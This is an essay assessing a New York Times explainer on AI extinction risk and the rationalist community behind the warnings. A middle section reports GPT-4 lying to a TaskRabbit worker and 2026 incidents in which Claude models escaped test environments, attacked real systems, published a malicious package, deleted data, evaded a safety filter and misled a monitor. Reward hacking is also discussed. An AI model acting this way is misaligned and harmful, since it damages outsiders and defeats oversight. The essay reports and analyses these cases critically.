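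Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, went through the evaluators' documents in 2023 and criticised the popular story. She argued that the testers had given GPT-4 far more guidance than most retellings suggested, so the episode was poor evidence that a machine had formed and carried out its own plan. People kept repeating the simpler version anyway, and in *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, thinkingaides quotes a later retelling that describes the hiring and the lie as perhaps the most frightening thing about GPT-4.

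Mitchell's criticism is right about the hiring but weaker about the lie. The testers asked GPT-4 to think aloud, but they didn't tell it to deceive the worker, and it came up with the excuse itself. The episode can't show how often GPT-4 would lie, because it is a single conversation that the testers had arranged. The lie is also an odd example of a bad habit learned from data, since GPT-4's reasoning connects it to the task it had been given.

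### The break-ins of 2026

For three years, most examples of AI agents going badly wrong came from arranged tests like this one. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. This prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth.

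In all four, a Claude model was doing a hacking exercise in which it had to find a hidden piece of text on a target machine. The instructions said it had no internet access, but someone had set up the environment wrongly and it did. Anthropic's assessment of September 2026 describes what followed, in runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours:

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
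- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into an outside system, then stopped when it realised that the system was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Anthropic first explained the incidents as something close to an operational failure, since the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident while changing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same computer output without the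 earlier steps, were much more likely to recognise it as real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it was reckless in pursuing the task.

This fits the first part of Metz's scenario well, in which a system does something nobody wanted, but not the second, in which it fights to keep running. In the four cases, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the exercise. METR (2026) sorts incidents by how far an agent knowingly oversteps its instructions and by what it does to avoid detection. Mythos 5 knowingly went far beyond its instructions but, by Anthropic's account, did nothing to avoid detection. GPT-4 did nearly the reverse when it told the TaskRabbit worker a small lie during a task the testers had approved.

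There are reasons for caution about the finding on concealment. Anthropic was judging its own models, though it has given METR wide access for an independent investigation. When researchers questioned Mythos 5 afterwards, it was more likely to admit possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer. The finding also leaves out a separate case in the UK AI Security Institute's testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and that it took a series of unauthorised actions.

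Mythos 5 came closest to resisting in reruns with a filter that blocks dangerous actions. It often tried to get round the block with a similar action, which the filter usually blocked too. Anthropic thinks the safeguards on its public products, which were not used in the tests, would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth. But another of its monitors, which reads records afterwards, would probably have missed Mythos 5 altogether. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the monitor also accepted the model's statements about a simulation. With those statements removed, it flagged about half.

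The incidents also suggest a better explanation for AI misbehaviour than the one Metz gave, the text that systems learn from. Anthropic suspects reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its trainers wanted. In a simplified re-creation of the attack on Hugging Face, none of Anthropic's production models attacked, but a model that researchers had trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. Anthropic has not found a single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, but it regrets leaving out some training exercises that reward a model for accepting failure. It chose the version without them after staff found it much more usable, a small example of the pressure that Aguirre describes.

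In a re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident, newer Claude models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, which is still uncomfortably high but an improvement on about 80% for Mythos 5. The real incidents are better evidence than any staged test could be of whether an agent will harm outsiders when nobody has arranged the victims. They don't show how likely a much larger disaster is. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found only these four cases, but very few of those records can have involved both a hacking task and an accidental internet connection, so four in 481 million is not a useful measure of the risk.

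### Power grids, markets and weapons

Metz's scenario also depends on people connecting AI to vital infrastructure, and he gives no evidence that anyone was doing so. Official bodies have since treated this as a practical matter. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI trading systems might learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. The warning closely resembles Leahy's example of a system that starts a revolution because it holds oil futures.

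In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and other countries issued joint guidance on using AI in power stations, waterworks and factories. They advised operators to keep people in charge and design systems to fail safely, and warned against letting language models make safety decisions. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on weapons requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which is looser than requiring a person to approve every shot.

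These warnings and rules show that officials take the connection seriously, but not that an AI system has ever come close to bringing down a grid or a market. They also deal with connections that people make deliberately, but nobody chose to connect Mythos 5 to a security company's database, which it reached over the ordinary internet after a mistake in setting up a test.

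## What critics said about the article and about coverage like it

Hardly anyone seems to have written about the explainer itself. The clearest direct reaction is *EY in the New York Times* (2023), a short post published the same day on LessWrong, the site founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky ("EY"). The post calls Metz's piece "a good article", even though the passage it quotes about Yudkowsky describes his readers as "a community of believers".

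Other complaints that seem to apply to the explainer were about something else. Schneier expressed surprise at the extinction headlines nine days before the explainer appeared. Melanie Mitchell criticised the popular version of the Captcha story, not Metz's in particular. In *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*, the rationalist blogger Zack M. Davis objected to an article from 2025.

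Metz had caused much more controversy in February 2021 with an article about Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with rationalists. The blog's author, a psychiatrist who wrote as Scott Alexander, had taken it down the year before because the Times planned to print his full name. The Scholar's Stage's *The Framers and the Framed* says the article misrepresented the blog, the rationalists and their connection with Silicon Valley. Many rationalists have distrusted Metz ever since, and commenters under Davis's interview were still bringing up the affair in 2025.

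### "A community of believers"

The explainer, as reprinted in the Oman Observer, says Yudkowsky's online posts produced a community "called rationalists or effective altruists". This is right only about the rationalists. Effective altruism grew up largely in Oxford, where in 2009 the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill began asking people to pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities, at first mainly ones that fight poverty. Many effective altruists later began to worry about AI, and plenty of people belong to both groups. But Metz's wording implies that someone who gives money for malaria nets is a follower of Yudkowsky, whom they may never have read.

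The posts that drew in the rationalists were also mostly about how to think, not about AI. Metz later gave a better account himself, in a conversation Davis recorded in October 2025. Metz recalled a message in which Yudkowsky complained that he didn't have the people he needed to build a safe AI, and said every movement needs a book. A few years later Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays on reasoning, now known as the Sequences. LessWrong at first even banned discussion of existential risk.

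Jessica Taylor, who used to work at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought this was quite a clever strategy. Yudkowsky wanted at least 20 people who could discuss AI without making elementary mistakes, and the ban made him look less like a propagandist. Metz asked whether these readers took up AI because they already followed Yudkowsky, and both Taylor and Davis thought so. Michael Vassar, who once ran MIRI under its earlier name, objected that people had been thinking about AI before the essays appeared. "Believers" is a loaded word, but Taylor and Davis, both insiders, agreed with Metz that Yudkowsky's worries had spread along with his lessons in reasoning.

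The word fits less well with how much the rationalists disagree. In an August 2025 email to Metz, Davis listed some of the disputes. The researcher Steven Byrnes expected language models to level off and other designs to overtake them. Taylor had written an essay called "The AI Timelines Scam", about people's incentives to invent reasons why powerful AI must be near. Vassar thought METR's work on time horizons was probably bogus, because otherwise there would have been more impressive commercial uses of AI agents.

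Metz's most striking claim, that Yudkowsky and his writings "played key roles" in the creation of both OpenAI and DeepMind, holds up well. In his 2021 article, Metz reported that Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg to the investor Peter Thiel in 2010, at Thiel's house in San Francisco, and that Thiel's firm then invested in the lab they founded, DeepMind. For OpenAI, the best witness is Sam Altman, who was there when the company began and wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start it. Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for speeding up AI. (Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, omits the "might" and describes Yudkowsky as someone Altman "thinks deserves a Nobel Prize".) Altman was partly teasing a man who had come to regard OpenAI as a disaster, so the compliment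 may be exaggerated.

Metz doesn't mention that Yudkowsky opposed what these companies went on to do. In March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote in Time that governments should shut down all large AI training runs, everywhere and indefinitely. The explainer moves straight from his influence on the labs to effective altruists who thought "they were in the best position to build it", so a newcomer would assume Yudkowsky agreed with them.

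The explainer also describes the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute as "closely tied" to the movement, which is fair but vague. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that developed alongside effective altruism, gave the Center more than $5 million in 2022. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, helped set up the Future of Life Institute and has also given money to MIRI. Without details like these, readers can't tell whether Metz means the organisations share donors, staff or just opinions.

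He goes further in calling the community "enormously influential" in universities, government think tanks and the tech industry. The Scholar's Stage had argued in response to the 2021 article that rationalists were not typical of Silicon Valley and had far less influence there than the Times wanted its readers to believe. Both could be right, because a few thousand people with unusual opinions may have little influence on most technology companies but a great deal on the handful that build the most powerful AI.

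### Why the origin of a belief matters

Even if Metz were right about every link between Yudkowsky and the letters, that would have no bearing on how dangerous AI is. Philosophers call rejecting a belief because of where it came from the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he got the idea of the benzene ring from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accepted the ring because it explained how benzene behaves.

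The post *Stereotyping EA's as "weird"*, on a forum for effective altruists, criticizes a different Times article, an opinion essay that asked how scared we should be of AI. The essay dwelt on the rationalists' group houses, polyamory and psychedelics, and suggested that readers should be angry that the most alarming claims came from the people closest to rationalism. The post argues that such writing lets readers dismiss the arguments without hearing them. Some commenters thought the stereotype was partly true. The post's complaint applies much less to Metz's explainer, which presents the arguments of three worried people before it discusses the community behind the warnings.

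The origin of a belief matters when you are asked to accept it on other people's authority, and the extinction statement in effect relied on the authority of its signatories. If ten experts separately reach the same answer, their agreement is good evidence, but if nine of them took the answer from the tenth, they add much less unless they also checked it. A reader counting signatures therefore needs to know how many of the signatories got their fears from the same essays.

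This makes Geoffrey Hinton's views especially relevant. Davis pointed out to Metz that Hinton put the existential threat at more than 50% before allowing for colleagues who disagreed, which lowers his usual figure to 10% to 20%, and that he clearly hadn't got his view from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. Metz replied that he had pushed back on much of what Hinton told him, and that many of Hinton's own students disagreed with their teacher. That is a good reason to doubt Hinton's figure, but it doesn't answer Davis's question of whether Hinton's fear could have come from the rationalists.

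Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, argues that journalists spread panic by passing on extreme predictions, and that they should report how much influence effective altruists and rationalists have over the debate. Metz had already done much of the latter, but he didn't look into who was paying for the campaign, which readers would need to know to judge how far the alarm was organised.

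### From "believers" to "techno-religion"

Metz made the religious comparison much more openly in *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (August 2025). It describes Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley where rationalists gather, as "a temple to the pursuit of artificial intelligence" and mentions its stained-glass windows.

Other publications disagreed about whether this was an attack. The Nerd Reich's *Tech cult compound rises in Berkeley* quoted the article under a photograph of Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist and convicted fraudster, in prison. SFist's *NYT Gives Some Slightly Better PR to Berkeley Rationalist Group* (2025) wondered whether someone at the Times had done the rationalists a favour, and found it remarkable that Metz never mentioned the Zizians, a small offshoot of the movement whose members' arrests had been in the news that year.

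Davis thought the article was an attack, and on 12 August he went through its wording with Metz. He asked why Metz had written "near-religious concerns about A.I.", since the sentence would have been perfectly informative without "near-religious". He was more annoyed by the audio commentary, in which Metz said there was no hard evidence that AI would soon match the human brain and called the prediction "an argument based on faith". Davis said the people making the prediction had written hundreds of thousands of words of reasons. He said Metz could call those reasons bad, or quote experts who thought so, but that an uncertain argument was not a leap of faith.

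Metz answered that his job was to explain things to laypeople, who might otherwise take the warnings at face value and think ChatGPT was about to attack them. He said readers needed to know about the "gap" between predictions of human-level AI within a year or two and people's knowledge of how to build it. He also pointed out that the rationalists had been comparing themselves to a religion for years, often in stronger language than his.

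He had a point about the gap. Spencer Greenberg had found a similar one in 2023, when he asked Connor Leahy how an AI system would get from blackmail to the end of the world. But a gap makes an argument incomplete, and the prediction that AI will stay harmless has gaps too. Davis's best objection was that clever people on both sides were making uncertain arguments, but Metz used the word "faith" for only one side. A commenter under the interview defended Metz by suggesting that many readers are religious and might take "near-religious" to mean simply morally demanding or concerned with the end of the world. That reading is plausible for "near-religious", but hardly for "based on faith", which comes straight after "no hard evidence".

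Davis did offer some evidence, METR's finding that the length of task AI could complete was doubling every seven months. Metz replied that METR had also found that AI tools slowed programmers down, that trends sometimes stop, and that these ones were "logarithmic, they're not exponential". The last part is wrong. If a quantity starts at h and doubles every d months, after t months it has reached

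h × 2^(t/d)

which is exponential growth. METR's charts often use a logarithmic scale, on which exponential growth appears as a straight line, and this may be what Metz had in mind. His general caution about trends was reasonable, but this one went on to speed up.

In his email eight days later, Davis made a different argument. If belief in AI's enormous powers worked like a religion, he wrote, the movement should have formed around Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who promises immortality and a merger with machines. Kurzweil fits the comparison much better than Yudkowsky but never gathered a similar following. Davis thought Yudkowsky succeeded because his essays on reasoning were credible to people who already knew some science. This explains part of Yudkowsky's appeal, though religions have also attracted learned people with careful reasoning. Metz thanked him and said he wanted to explain this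 position to others, and that other people's positions deserved space too.

When they met again in October, Metz asked where the comparison with religion failed. Davis replied that you can check whether a text appeals to reasoning and experiments or to divine revelation. He conceded that arguing over what the founder's writings really mean is rather like a religion. Taylor recalled someone at MIRI or a related organisation telling her, around 2016 or 2017, that humanity would have no chance without Yudkowsky personally. Details like these explain why outsiders keep making the comparison, and Metz could have reported them without describing anyone's argument as faith.

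Metz returned to the theme in May 2026 with an article about how AI builders dismissed Pope Leo's warnings. New Savanna's *Building a machine God* (2026) quotes his account of Jeremy Nixon, a founder of a San Francisco "hacker house", who told Metz he had met a generation of scientists who shunned traditional religion in favour of technology. Nixon makes the comparison with religion as an insider. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres says that those who fear AI and those who want to speed it up belong to the same futuristic faith. Davis might still reject that view, but it would address his complaint that Metz was singling out one side.

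### The falling brick

Metz discussed the risk with the rationalists at that October meeting, where Vassar had a copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Metz agreed that a machine could obviously do great harm, but said it was just as obvious that a brick could fall on his head and kill him when he walked out of his house. Vassar replied that "the probabilities are obviously different". When asked to explain, he said that even a child could see it, which gave Metz little to report.

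Taylor was more helpful and tried a rough calculation, assuming that superintelligence arrives on a random day in the next hundred years. The chance that it arrives today is then about 1 in 36,500, and multiplying this by the chance that it kills everyone gives your risk of dying from it today. Metz had also suggested a comparison with car accidents, which kill about 40,000 of some 340 million Americans a year, or roughly one person in three million each day. On Taylor's assumption, AI would be more dangerous than cars if a superintelligence had more than about a 1.2% chance of killing everyone.

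Metz objected that he had asked about today, not the next hundred years, and he was right. Taylor had admitted that spreading the chance evenly over the century was not exactly correct, and the chance on a day in 2025 was much lower than an equal share because no known system was close to superintelligence. Vassar suggested that an AI nobody knew about might kill people, but even Davis thought a secret lab was rather improbable.

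Metz was then wrong to say that the AI was hypothetical and the brick was not, because bricks exist. A brick that comes loose just as he opens his front door is hypothetical too, as both Davis and Vassar told him. The difference is that people can use records of accidental deaths to work out how often they happen, whereas nobody has any record of what superintelligences do. That makes any estimate of the danger from AI much less reliable, but it doesn't mean the danger is small.

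He also asked why anyone would spend their life trying to prevent something that probably won't happen. Davis said that they didn't think the probability was low. Another answer doesn't depend on the exact probability. The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. A falling brick kills one person, so a risk too small to keep Metz indoors might still be far too large if it applied to everyone at once. The principle needs some lower limit on probability, or we end up with the Pascal's wager that Etzioni complained about.

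### Does extinction talk distract from present harms?

Price was replying to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. The editorial's objection was common in 2023. Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's research on AI ethics, made it with Emily Bender and two colleagues within days of the pause letter. They said AI was already causing harm, and listed exploited workers, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. Sarah Myers West also criticized the letter in AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and Several Other Technologists Call for a Pause*. She worried about Google and Microsoft dominating the market and about creative workers losing their jobs, and said that hypothetical risks distract from "the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now."

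The objection persisted after the letters, and *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) cites Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff for the view that stories about an AI takeover divert attention from the companies gathering economic and computing power. The paper ranks risks by the evidence for them. It puts observable risks, such as lost jobs, on the first level and misaligned superintelligence, which it calls speculative, on the second.

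*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs and evaluates popular arguments, including the distraction argument. This argument assumes that talk of extinction takes attention away from present harms and that the lost attention is worth more than whatever the talk achieves. Neither premise implies that the risk of extinction is unreal. Someone who thinks AI may well kill everyone within ten years could accept the first premise and reject the second. Price asks why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, since regulation has to deal with both and they are connected.

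Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the first premise in three survey experiments published in 2025. They asked 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain to read headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its present harms or praised its benefits, and then to say how much various risks worried them. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them considerably more overall.

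This is strong evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry about AI, but weaker evidence about Myers West's objection, which concerns what regulators do. Legislators have limited time and foundations have limited money, and we can't predict much about how they will use either from what people say in a survey just after reading some headlines. Newspapers also have limited space, though an article about extinction, like Metz's, can't be expected to cover everything.

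Events have also made it harder to separate AI's present dangers from its hypothetical ones. The break-in by Claude Mythos 5 harmed a real company, and it came from the kind of reckless behaviour that people who warn about extinction fear.
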